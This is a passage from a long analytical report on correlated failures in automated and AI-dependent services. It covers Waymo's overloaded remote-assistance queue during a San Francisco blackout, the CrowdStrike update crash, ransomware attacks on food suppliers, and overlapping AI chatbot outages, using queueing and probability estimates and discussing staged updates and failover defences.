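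Several experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith considered both this and poor management of the queue for remote help. Waymo's account supports the second explanation. The company could see requests piling up, so many of the cars must still have been connected.

A small remote team can normally support a large fleet because cars need help at different times. Waymo told the supervisors in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If each car needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others, then on average 30 cars need help at once, and a team of 70 is almost never fully occupied. If a blackout causes 800 of the cars to need help 10% of the time, those 800 need 80 operators and the other 2,200 still need 22, so the team is short by 32 even if everyone is on duty. This surge in demand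 makes failures correlated, because one event leads hundreds of cars to request the same kind of help.

When requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, the wait keeps growing. In a hypothetical example, staff clear 50 requests a minute while 80 arrive, so the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes it is 600, and a new request waits 600 / 50 = 12 minutes. If arrivals then fall to 40 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes another hour to clear, so the 20-minute surge disrupts the service for 80 minutes in total.

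The real queue was probably worse, because a car that waits in a traffic lane creates more work. In images from that evening, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If the car at the front is twentieth in the queue for help, the car behind it still can't move even if it gets help first.

The hotline was not an independent fallback. Waymo said the surge in requests had also delayed answers there, according to a summary of the March hearing from the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. Work then passed to the city's dispatchers and firefighters, who were already busier than usual. In failure-analysis terms, the blackout was the common cause, and the shift of work to the city was a cascade.

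### Whether Waymo should have been ready

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. Waymo's timeline partly supports this view, since the company took about 55 minutes to suspend service after requests surged. At the invented rates above, the backlog would have reached 1,650 by then. An earlier suspension would have left some people without transport while trains were also disrupted, but the city was already advising residents to stay at home.

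Koopman worries more about an earthquake. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, he argued that regulators should now require proof that Waymo could handle one. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations. Matthew Wansley, a law professor, wants companies to take part in simulated emergencies before a real one. An earthquake could block roads and bring down mobile networks, and extra remote workers would not help then because the cars could not connect to them.

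Smith criticises how the company manages its fleet. If the system handles each car separately, it may not detect that 200 requests come from one blackout, or that one stuck car is blocking five others. A system that managed the fleet as a whole could give one answer to all 200 requests, free the cars in the right order and keep other cars out of the area.

Waymo has adopted part of this approach. It called the blackout a "novel challenge" and said it had made two changes by the end of January. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of checks they request. In the example, halving the requests from 80 to 40 a minute would prevent any backlog. But the cars would make more decisions without a human check, though judging by the 7,000 crossings, they usually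 seem to handle dark signals well.

These changes deal mainly with dark traffic signals, and Waymo was less forthcoming about its capacity for other surges. At the March hearing it apologised and took responsibility for the "communication gaps", but it could not say how many staff it had added. It had argued earlier, in a filing to the CPUC, that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the regulator's current proceeding, which is hard to reconcile with the 40-minute delay to an ambulance.

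### New rules in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026, partly to implement a law passed in 2024, before the blackout. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. If officials declare an emergency zone, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. The DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet if safety requires it. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

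The rule on emergency zones addresses a gap. Dispatchers had sent two messages telling companies to avoid the Grant Avenue fire, and a Waymo still blocked the street. But an order to leave does not help if the car won't move until a remote worker responds.

A second law, SB 1246, addresses the cause of the backlog more directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they may need at once, and must tell local authorities where their cars are during a fleetwide failure. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), adds that companies must have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every request. Cities can seek up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after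 an official asks for a technician.

The law has two weaknesses for crisis planning. Companies calculate the maximum number of sessions from their own hazard analysis, so a company that does not consider a citywide blackout could still plan for too few. The duty to respond immediately also lapses when a wider telecoms failure beyond the company's control cuts off the cars. That exception is reasonable, since no company can answer a request it never receives, but it leaves the earthquake case largely unaddressed.

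San Francisco had asked the CPUC to require companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, test them in exercises with the city, and share data on where and for how long cars stop. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September, covers exemptions, permits and airports but has no section on emergency planning. The city has little power to impose such requirements itself.

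### Crowds and floods in 2026

On 4 July 2026, three days after the DMV's emergency rules took effect, Waymo's cars got stuck again when more than 100,000 people came to the San Francisco waterfront for fireworks. Dozens stalled in the traffic afterwards, and several ran out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reported that some people were stuck behind the stalled cars for over three hours. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for standards covering extraordinary conditions as well as typical ones, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Waymo replied that it had successfully served other major events, including World Cup matches.

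In November a storm flooded some of the city's streets. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several Waymos could not get through and caused traffic jams, and that the company paused its service. Two days later Waymo issued a recall, carried out by software update, because its cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police often direct traffic this way during outages. They did so in the December blackout, so a car that detects that the signals are out may still be unable to handle the junction.

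Both incidents show that one event can still immobilise many cars at once, and the fleet has grown from about 2,500 at the time of the blackout to nearly 4,000 in August 2026. Neither incident shows that the remote team was overloaded again. Flat batteries and flooded roads are different problems, and some human drivers would have been stuck too.

### Emergency calls and medical scans

Any service in which AI passes uncertain cases to people can build up the same kind of queue. The number of cases those people receive is

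cases for people = total cases × share the AI hands over

A crisis can raise both the number of calls and the share that an AI system hands to people. Suppose a system takes 1,000 emergency calls a day and hands 10% of them, or 100, to dispatchers. In a disaster, calls rise by 40%, as they did in San Francisco. Callers also describe situations that were rare in the system's training data, so it hands over 25%. Dispatchers now receive 1,400 × 0.25 = 350 calls, three and a half times as many as usual. A manager who had planned for 40% more work would be badly short of staff.

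Seoul's callbot is even more constrained because it works only when the regular lines are full. If it is unsure about a call, there may be no dispatcher free to take it. Callers who wait too long may also hang up and ring again, which adds to the queue much as stalled cars do.

A hospital might use AI to clear normal scans and send doubtful ones to radiologists. A waiting scan does not block the others, so radiologists can take the most urgent first. But these are hard to identify, because the AI is least able to rank the scans it finds doubtful. After a major accident, the hospital may also need the same radiologists in the emergency department, where they would still have to be practised at working without the software.

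The designers of such a service must decide what it does when nobody answers in time. A Waymo stays where it is, which is fairly safe for one car on a quiet street but dangerous when hundreds do it in a city where many ambulances are on the road. The data centres in Virginia had a similar problem with battery settings that made sense for a single building. An emergency line could treat every unanswered case as urgent, but in a disaster that might leave no ambulances free. It could instead ask callers a few fixed questions, which is cruder than using either the AI or a dispatcher but does not get slower as more people call.

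## Faulty updates, ransomware and rushed patches

The San Francisco blackout overloaded one company's staff in one city. A fault in shared software can reach much farther, because a supplier can install the same faulty update on computers in dozens of countries within minutes. An attacker who breaks into one supplier can likewise stop work at many of its customers. Distance and spare generators don't protect customers from either problem.

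Mostly ordinary IT software, not AI, failed in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, two attacks on supply chain firms and a run of outages in November 2026. But AI services rely on much of the same software. AI may also have contributed indirectly to the most recent outages by finding security flaws faster than organisations could safely fix them.

### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Its Windows program, Falcon, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can track almost everything the computer does. Unlike most application errors, an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

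CrowdStrike let customers stay one or two versions behind on the Falcon program itself, so that others would encounter any bugs first. It released small content files, which describe what new attacks look like, far more often and sent them to all customers at once.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty content file for its Falcon security software. The file required Falcon to check 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first, it read a part of memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's tool for checking such files was also written for 21 inputs, so it passed the file. Earlier files of the same type had accepted any value for the last input, so months of normal use had not exposed the mismatch. Computers whose owners had kept an older version of Falcon as a precaution crashed too, because that setting did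 not cover content files.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, less than 1% of the total by Microsoft's estimate. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, attributes the crashes to a routine update that was not tested enough, and cites an estimate of $5.4 billion in direct losses for Fortune 500 companies alone.

Withdrawing the file did little for machines that had already crashed. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so most of them crashed again on every restart, before they could download a correction. Someone had to start each computer in a restricted mode, delete the file and restart it. If the disk was encrypted, the technician first needed a long recovery key for that machine, and some organisations kept those keys on servers that had also crashed. If a hospital group had 10,000 crashed computers and each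 took ten minutes to repair, forty technicians working without a break would need about 42 hours.

The update went out just after midnight in New York, when many American office computers were switched off, so they never received the file. Hospitals and emergency call centres keep their computers running all night. For any two of these computers running Falcon, the simultaneous update was such a strong coupling factor that beta for this fault was close to 1.

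### Hospitals and emergency lines without their computers

Hospitals delayed, diverted or cancelled some procedures on the day of the CrowdStrike outage, according to the American Hospital Association's advisory *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024). The outage also affected hospitals indirectly, because some local emergency call centres were down.

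Those centres failed in different ways. In New Hampshire, call-takers could see 911 calls arriving but could not answer them. Alaska's state police gave out alternative phone numbers. Phoenix could still answer calls but lost its computerised dispatch system, so dispatchers sent crews out manually. An AI model that ranks calls would have been little use in any of these places, even if its cloud service was working, because staff had no working screen on which to see the ranking.

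Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, cancelled non-urgent surgery and appointments. Clinicians elsewhere in the group's hospitals had to document care on paper. By 25 July, hospitals had made "tremendous progress" in restoring their most important systems, according to AHA (2024). Healthcare Brew reports that two years later Mass General Brigham's executives see preparing for such disruptions as one of the main lessons, and that hospitals can practise for them in planned drills.

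The best attempt to measure the disruption comes from researchers at the University of California San Diego, who published it in *JAMA Network Open* in July 2025. They used repeated scans of hospitals' internet-facing services to find those that stopped responding around the time of the update. Of the 2,232 American hospitals they could scan, 759 (34%) had at least one such outage. They counted 1,098 affected services and tried to identify each from what it normally showed to the internet. Roughly a fifth served patient care directly, for example by giving staff access to health records or monitoring fetuses, but the researchers could not classify more than half. Most of the affected services came back within six hours, but a small minority took more than two days.

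CrowdStrike rejected the findings, objecting that the researchers had not checked whether the affected networks used its software and that Microsoft's Azure cloud had suffered a separate outage at about the same time. The objection is reasonable, and the count of 759 probably includes some hospitals that lost a service for another reason. But the scans could not detect computers inside a hospital's own network, where most of the crashed machines were. A hospital could have lost hundreds of ward computers while its internet-facing services kept responding. The study is therefore good evidence that disruption was widespread, but weaker evidence of exactly how many hospitals were affected. It did not measure harm to patients.

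### Two attacks on the food supply

Blue Yonder, an American subsidiary of Panasonic, sells software that forecasts demand, plans stock and schedules work. The company advertises much of this software as AI. On 21 November 2024, a week before Thanksgiving, a ransomware attack disrupted servers that Blue Yonder ran for its customers. Ransomware locks a victim's data so that the attackers can demand payment to release it.

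Starbucks lost the system it used to schedule baristas and record their hours. Its cafes stayed open, and managers recorded hours by hand so that staff could still be paid. In Britain, the supermarket chain Morrisons lost its warehouse management system for fresh food and switched to a backup process, but some shops received less than they had ordered. Morrisons later reported that the attack had hurt its Christmas trading. Its rival Sainsbury's also lost some functions, but it had a contingency plan and had its service back within days. Blue Yonder gradually restored service to other customers, and the work continued into December.

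These retailers described losing warehouse and scheduling software, not AI forecasts. But the attack shows how an AI planning tool could fail even when its model works, because a warehouse can't use forecasts it doesn't receive. Blue Yonder reported no suspicious activity in a separate environment that it ran on Microsoft's public cloud, so the attack could have affected two customers with the same product differently, depending on where their software ran.

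The attack on United Natural Foods (UNFI) affected shops through their supplier. UNFI is the main distributor for Whole Foods and delivers to about 30,000 locations in North America. On 5 June 2025 it found intruders in its network and took some systems offline to contain them, which stopped it from processing orders normally. It shipped what it could using manual workarounds, but shelves emptied at Whole Foods and other shops. UNFI took about three weeks to restore its electronic ordering and invoicing.

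UNFI later estimated that it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales. It sells about $31 billion of goods a year, so the loss equaled about a fifth of three weeks' normal sales. The manual fallback probably worked better over the whole period than photographs of bare shelves suggested, though it must have worked much worse than average in the first few days.

Blue Yonder's customers still had food and lorries but had lost part of the system they used to decide what to send where. UNFI's customers had working software but no deliveries. They could try other distributors, but a rival is unlikely to keep enough spare stock and lorries to replace a company of UNFI's size, just as hospitals near an attacked one may struggle to cope with its patients. Shoppers can usually go to Sainsbury's if Morrisons runs out of vegetables, but the Blue Yonder attack weakened that backup because both supermarkets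 had bought software from the company.

Unlike heat waves and faulty files, ransomware attacks happen when someone chooses. An outage loses a retailer more money per day in its busiest month and gives it more reason to pay, so attacks may coincide with peak demand more often than accidental faults do. Nobody has shown that attackers struck Blue Yonder in November for this reason, and the attack on UNFI came in June. But planners who treat the timing of attacks as random probably underestimate the risk of one at peak demand.

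### A week of outages in November 2026

On 11 November 2026 a global outage interrupted Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and AI assistant Copilot. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft blamed a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun deploying over the summer. Microsoft said that "AI / agents" were not the cause, but it did not say what the fix was for.

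Two days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped planes from taking off anywhere in the United States. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the FAA's network had become unstable at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, affecting 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. Roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds were overwhelming old equipment. The FAA's early findings pointed to a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked both sites, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though it did not attribute all of them directly to the ground stop.

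The companies involved disagree about the fault. L3Harris blames two incompatible types of router and says a recent change from copper wire to fibre made the problem worse. HPE, which owns the router maker Juniper, replied that its device had worked "exactly as it was configured" (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). The head of the FAA told Congress on 1 December that a "bad installation" was responsible (ABC News, 2026, *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*). The fibre line was also flawed, according to AP (2026, *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*). These explanations all concern an equipment upgrade, not an urgent security fix. On the day of the outage, the FAA also ruled out its new AI system, SMART, as the cause (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*).

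On 16 November a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed customers' payments. Bank of America and Wells Fargo had outages that week too, and United Airlines delayed flights because of a fault in its own systems. On 17 November the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network for classified information. An internal update disrupted Apple's App Store and music service on the same day, and some customers could not sign in to Marriott's website.

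### Whether AI-driven patching was to blame

The proposed common cause starts with AI models that search software for security flaws. An unknown flaw may do no harm for years, but once one model can find it, attackers with a similar model may find it too. The software's owner then has to write and install a fix, or patch, quickly. If dozens of urgent patches arrive in the time it once took to test a few, some will be installed without proper testing and break something.

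There is good evidence that AI has increased this workload. Bank of America had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos and other models had found, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of America Deploys 4,000 Workers to Patch Vulnerabilities* (2026). In October AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide. In November the security startup Calif used AI to help find a serious flaw in Java, which many large companies depend on, and US authorities urged organisations to install the fix immediately.

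In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, says that the person approving a patch sees the AI's recommendation but not the other systems the patch will touch. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, by contrast, considers the disruption a necessary phase, like closing a bridge to repair a crack. He hopes the number of flaws will peak and then fall as organisations fix the underlying problems. If he is right, outages should become less frequent, unless new software adds flaws as fast as AI removes old ones.

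The evidence that such patches caused the November outages varies a great deal.

| Outage | Cause given by the organisation | Evidence for rushed patching |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Routine maintenance | Strong: the director of national intelligence blamed patches |
| Bank of America | Security patching | Fairly strong: its chief executive blamed it publicly |
| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | Disputed |
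| Microsoft | Hidden defect in a network fix | Weak: the purpose of the fix is unknown |
| Apple | Internal update | Weak: the purpose of the update is unknown |
| FAA | Faulty router installation | None |

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on Fox News that after the PHP alert some systems did "not come back up" as expected, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance, which is compatible with Clayton's account because installing patches is a normal part of maintenance.

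Senator Mark Warner's office linked the banks' outages to badly installed patches, and *The Washington Sun* reported that bank chiefs had told Congress the same. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the* (2026) called that report misleading because it rested on three anonymous sources and conflicted with JPMorgan's public explanation. The case became stronger for one bank six days later, when Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed the recent glitches on real-time patching against AI threats, according to Betz (2026) in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*. Moynihan should know, but an executive also has some reason to prefer this explanation, because it presents an outage as a side effect of strong security rather than an ordinary mistake. JPMorgan's bug could have come from a security patch, but the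 bank has not said so.

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication of an attack or of a link between the outages. Konkel (2026) likewise reported in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* that officials saw no connection between the FAA's failure and Microsoft's. These statements are evidence against one organisation's failure having caused the next, but the NSA and Bank of America outages could still have shared a cause if both organisations broke their systems while rushing to install patches.

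Chance could explain part of the cluster. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) cites the journalist John Herrman's view that it was probably a "lumpy coincidence". Suppose outages big enough to make national news happen independently, at an average of one a week. Four or more would then fall in the same week about 2% of the time, or roughly once a year, and seven or more about once in 230 years.

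The answer therefore depends heavily on which cases are counted. Microsoft, the FAA, the banks and the NSA make four, and United, Apple and Marriott bring the total to seven, all between 11 and 17 November. But after covering a nationwide ground stop, journalists were probably more interested than usual in minor failures such as a hotel's broken login page. A better test would compare how often systems fail in the days after an urgent security alert with how often they fail at other times. Banks and agencies have the maintenance logs needed for this comparison, but outsiders do not.

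### The trouble with updating everything at once

An unpatched flaw is a potential common cause of failure, because every organisation with the same software has the same weakness and one method of attack may work against all of them. Installing the patch everywhere removes that weakness, but it also puts the same new code on every machine at once. A fault in that code can then affect them all, as happened with the file CrowdStrike distributed to protect customers against a shared threat.

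Staged release is the usual compromise. The supplier first updates a small group of machines, often 1% or less, and watches for crashes, slow responses and complaints. If nothing goes wrong, it updates a larger group, and so on. If a problem appears, it stops and withdraws the update while most machines are still running the old version. Machines still waiting for the update stay exposed to the original flaw for longer, which is a real drawback because attackers learn from a patch's release that there is a flaw to look for.

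A calculation shows when it is worth delaying an update to test it. Suppose one update in 500 would crash every machine in a hospital group, and trying each update on 1% of the machines for a day reveals 95% of such faults.

chance of a crash across the group, updating all at once = 1/500 = 0.002

chance of a crash across the group, with a one-day trial = 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001

The trial lowers the risk by 0.19 percentage points. If a successful attack would do as much damage as the crash, the group should wait if the chance of such an attack during that day is below 0.19%, or about one in 500. If an attack would be ten times as bad, the limit falls to about one in 5,000. For a flaw that attackers are already using widely, the group should probably patch immediately and prepare its staff for an outage.

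The trial can often be much shorter than a day. CrowdStrike's file crashed machines almost immediately, so a one-hour trial on 1% of them would very likely have exposed the fault. About 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing its content files in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

AI can help attackers find and exploit flaws faster, which makes each day of waiting to install a patch more dangerous. But it can also lead to more patches, which increases the risk of installing them without a trial. If one update in 500 is bad, a group that installs 500 a year without trials can expect one crash across all its machines each year, and a group that installs 2,000 can expect four. With the one-day trial, a group that installs 2,000 a year could expect such a crash about once in five years. The trial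 would become less reliable with so many patches, though, because staff would have trouble telling which of that day's updates had made a machine fail.

### Faults that staged release does not catch

A trial finds only faults that appear while it is running. Microsoft began deploying its network fix in the summer, and the outage came in November. A defect that depends on a rare condition, such as unusually heavy traffic, can go unnoticed through every stage and then affect all the updated machines at once. For emergency services, that condition may well be the crisis, so a supplier that tests an update only on quiet days will miss some of the faults that matter most.

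Updating a few machines first limits the damage only if those machines cannot bring down the others, as the FAA's failure showed. L3Harris was replacing equipment site by site, and more than 70% of the move to fibre was complete, largely without interruption. But the sites shared a network, and messages from a couple of them could overload control centres across the country.

Updates to AI models are even harder to test, because a worse model may not crash. If a new version ranks 2% of urgent emergency calls too low, a supplier that monitors only errors and slow responses will not notice. The supplier could run the old and new versions side by side on the same calls and have people review the calls they rank differently. This takes longer, but the delay rarely leaves anyone exposed to attack, because most model changes are not urgent security fixes.

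A call centre that updates its backup a few days after its main system faces the same trade-off, because an attacker could exploit the old flaw on the backup during those days. A bad update or an attack alone should leave at least one system working, but if both happen in the same few days, the centre could lose both systems.

A hospital has good reason to ask its supplier to put it in the last group to receive an update. But if every hospital does this, the early groups will consist of offices and shops, which don't have hospital equipment or run at full load through the night. A fault that appears only under those conditions would go unnoticed until the last stage, when it would reach all the hospitals at once. At least a few hospitals have to update early, preferably on machines they can do without and at an hour when technicians are on site.

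## The overlapping AI outages of 3 September 2026

The outages of November 2026 mostly involved ordinary IT. Two months earlier, on the morning of Thursday 3 September, three of the best-known AI services failed: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, from SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). Many organisations plan to switch to another AI provider if their own fails, but that morning some would have switched from one failed service to another.

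### Three services in one morning

All times below are US Eastern. Most come from Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, and the time of OpenAI's fix comes from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:26 | Anthropic starts investigating errors in several Claude models |
| 9:30 | Grok fails on the web, on phones and for companies that build on it |
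| 10:43 | Some users lose access to ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex |
| About 10:45 to 11:15 | Complaints about Google's Gemini rise sharply |
| 11:17 | OpenAI applies a fix |
| 12:16 | Claude recovers |
| 12:55 | OpenAI declares its incident over |
| Shortly after 13:00 | Grok recovers |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes, from 10:43 to 12:16. This figure counts ChatGPT as affected after the fix. Up to the fix, the overlap was 34 minutes. OpenAI recorded a second period of errors later, so the true figure is probably between the two. Anthropic and OpenAI also reported raised error rates rather than a complete stop, and some of their users may have noticed nothing.

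Gemini is a doubtful fourth case. Google listed no incident that day. Downdetector, which collects user complaints, received about 500 reports for Gemini and more than 35,000 for ChatGPT, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*.

### The failure in Memphis

SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", as Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported. Anthropic called its problem an "infrastructure issue". OpenAI told WIRED that a "routing error" had made ChatGPT and Codex unavailable to some users, and later published a write-up of the incident. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited an outside cause in its comments to WIRED.

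Anthropic agreed in May to rent the whole capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre at the Memphis site, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. *xAI's Colossus Cluster* puts Anthropic's lease at roughly 325,000 AI chips for $1.25 billion a month, and says Google has contracted for about 110,000 more.

A more specific cause emerged about a week later. *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, a Chinese report by 杨 that cites the technology news site The Information, says construction work accidentally disrupted a power line. It says SpaceX acknowledged knock-on effects for tenants, including Anthropic and Google. It also says the company's first two data centres opened with only a fraction of the backup equipment that large cloud companies install, so one broken device could stop a whole cluster. New managers are now adding backup power and cooling, and testing sites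 more fully before they open.

This makes Memphis a good explanation for Grok and a fairly good one for Claude. The two services failed within minutes of each other. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that Claude's users received "overloaded" errors, as one would expect if Anthropic had lost servers while demand stayed the same. Anthropic also runs Claude on infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it may have lost only part of its capacity and moved work elsewhere. That would explain why Claude recovered most of an hour before Grok.

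Some evidence suggests otherwise. Anthropic logged its first errors slightly before SpaceXAI did, though companies often update status pages late. One Claude model had also failed for 19 minutes from 8:37, before the trouble in Memphis began, so Claude had at least one other problem that morning.

The problem in Memphis does not explain ChatGPT's outage, which started more than an hour later, and none of these accounts names OpenAI as a tenant there. Some coverage blamed a Microsoft cloud region in the eastern United States that supposedly served all three companies, but Notebookcheck found no such failure in Microsoft's incident history. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were working normally.

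### How likely was a coincidence?

Suppose three services are each down 0.5% of the time and fail independently. The time for which all three are down together is

0.005³ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 4 seconds a year

At that rate, a 34-minute overlap would occur about once every 500 years. The companies' published figures, which Notebookcheck collected on 4 September, allow a less hypothetical estimate. The API rows matter most for a hospital or dispatch system, because an API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model.

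| Service | Uptime over 90 days | Time down |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
| OpenAI's API | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
| Codex | 100% | None |
| Claude website | 99.4% | 13.0 hours |
| Claude API | 99.5% | 10.8 hours |
| Claude Code | 99.44% | 12.1 hours |

Notebookcheck gives no figure for Grok. If Grok is down 0.5% of the time, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok would all be down at once for, on average, 0.0036 × 0.006 × 0.005 of the year, or 3.4 seconds. A 34-minute overlap would then occur about once in 600 years.

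Both results greatly understate the chance of coincidence, because outages probably cluster in working hours, when traffic is heaviest and engineers make most of their changes. If all three services had all their outages in the same quarter of the week, each would be down four times as often during those hours. The expected overlap would be 4³ / 4 = 16 times longer, and a 34-minute overlap would occur about once in 37 years.

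The calculation also covers only these three services, which were chosen because they failed. Journalists would have been just as interested in an overlap among any other three large AI services. Six services make 20 groups of three, so if all six are about equally reliable, an overlap among any three of them is 20 times as likely. That raises the expected frequency to about once in two years.

Published uptime figures probably also understate the disruption. OpenAI reported 100% uptime for Codex over a period that included 3 September, even though it listed four Codex components as affected that day, so the figure must leave out some partial failures. If each service were down twice as often as reported, the overlap would be eight times longer.

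Reports of earlier overlapping outages also suggest that such mornings are not extraordinary. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* describes simultaneous outages of ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity, apparently in June 2024. LADbible reported that users complained about Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot during a ChatGPT outage in April 2026, and PulseAugur lists a developer's account of Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all failing on 2 June. Complaints are weak evidence, since users sometimes blame the wrong service. But if even some of these overlaps were real, the figure of once in 600 years is clearly wrong.

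If a problem in Memphis caused both the Grok and Claude outages, only ChatGPT's has to be a coincidence. OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July and 19 in August, or 55 in 62 days. At that rate, there was about a 10% chance that a new incident would begin during the 2 hours and 50 minutes when Claude was failing, and a higher chance if incidents cluster in working hours. Many of the 55 were probably too small to make the news, so the chance of a prominent failure was lower, though still far from negligible.

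### Did users overload the next service?

Some people on X suggested that users of Grok and Claude moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. This is possible but not very convincing. ChatGPT failed more than 70 minutes after the other two, although users would have started looking for an alternative at once. People arriving from Grok and Claude also may not have added much to ChatGPT's normal traffic, since The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reports that OpenAI's platform has 900 million weekly users.

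OpenAI's stated cause does not completely rule out overload. On 14 July 2026, a routing change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of its capacity, which OpenAI said overloaded those servers for about 40 minutes. Extra users could make a mistake like that worse, but the mistake would still have to happen, and a rival's outage played no part in the July one.

The domino explanation fits Gemini better. Complaints rose from about 10:45 to 11:15, almost exactly the 34 minutes before OpenAI's fix. Tauschek reports that third-party monitoring also showed failed requests to Gemini's API. Google's rented servers in Memphis are a less likely cause, because the outage there had begun more than an hour earlier. Users and software leaving ChatGPT could have briefly overloaded Gemini, but without confirmation from Google this is only a plausible guess.

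Most likely, then, one power failure disabled Grok and some of Claude's capacity that morning, and ChatGPT failed separately.

### How failover can overload a backup

A large provider's failure endangers a small provider more than the reverse. Suppose a small provider, B, can answer 60 requests a second and normally receives 40. If a large provider, A, fails and its customers' software automatically sends B another 60 requests a second, B has to turn away 40 of every 100 requests.

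Retries make this much worse, because many programs respond to an error by sending the same request again. If each request can be retried three times, B receives about 290 attempts a second and can still answer only 60. About four in ten requests fail on every attempt, even for B's original customers, who had no problem until A failed. In practice B would probably answer fewer than 60, because rejecting requests uses some of B's capacity and its servers may finish answers for users who have already given up.

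AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, add to the load. An agent can lose several minutes of work when a request fails, as Tauschek points out, and may have to repeat many earlier requests to get back to where it was. It may also repeat an action, so a freight agent that loses its connection just after booking a lorry could book a second one when it retries. Giving each booking a unique number prevents this, because the booking system can recognise the repeat.

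Several defences limit the overload, and they work best together:

- **Delayed retries.** A program waits one second before its first retry, then two, then four, with a random variation so that thousands of programs do not retry at the same moment.
- **Circuit breakers.** If, say, half of the last 20 requests failed, the program stops sending requests for 30 seconds and uses its fallback. It then sends a single test request and resumes only if that succeeds.
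- **Rate limits.** The provider caps how many requests it accepts from each customer and rejects the rest quickly, before they use up expensive computing time.
- **Reserved capacity.** A customer pays the provider to keep some servers available for it, even when others are waiting.

Rate limits protect a provider but can shut out a customer that needs it as a backup. An emergency call centre that normally sends B ten test requests a day may have a low limit, and would discover this only when it sends all its calls there. Reserved capacity solves that problem. If the call centre has reserved 5 of B's 60 requests a second, B can answer all the call centre's requests while other customers compete for the remaining 55. The call centre has to pay for that capacity all year, and the reservation is useful only if B has not promised the same servers to someone else.

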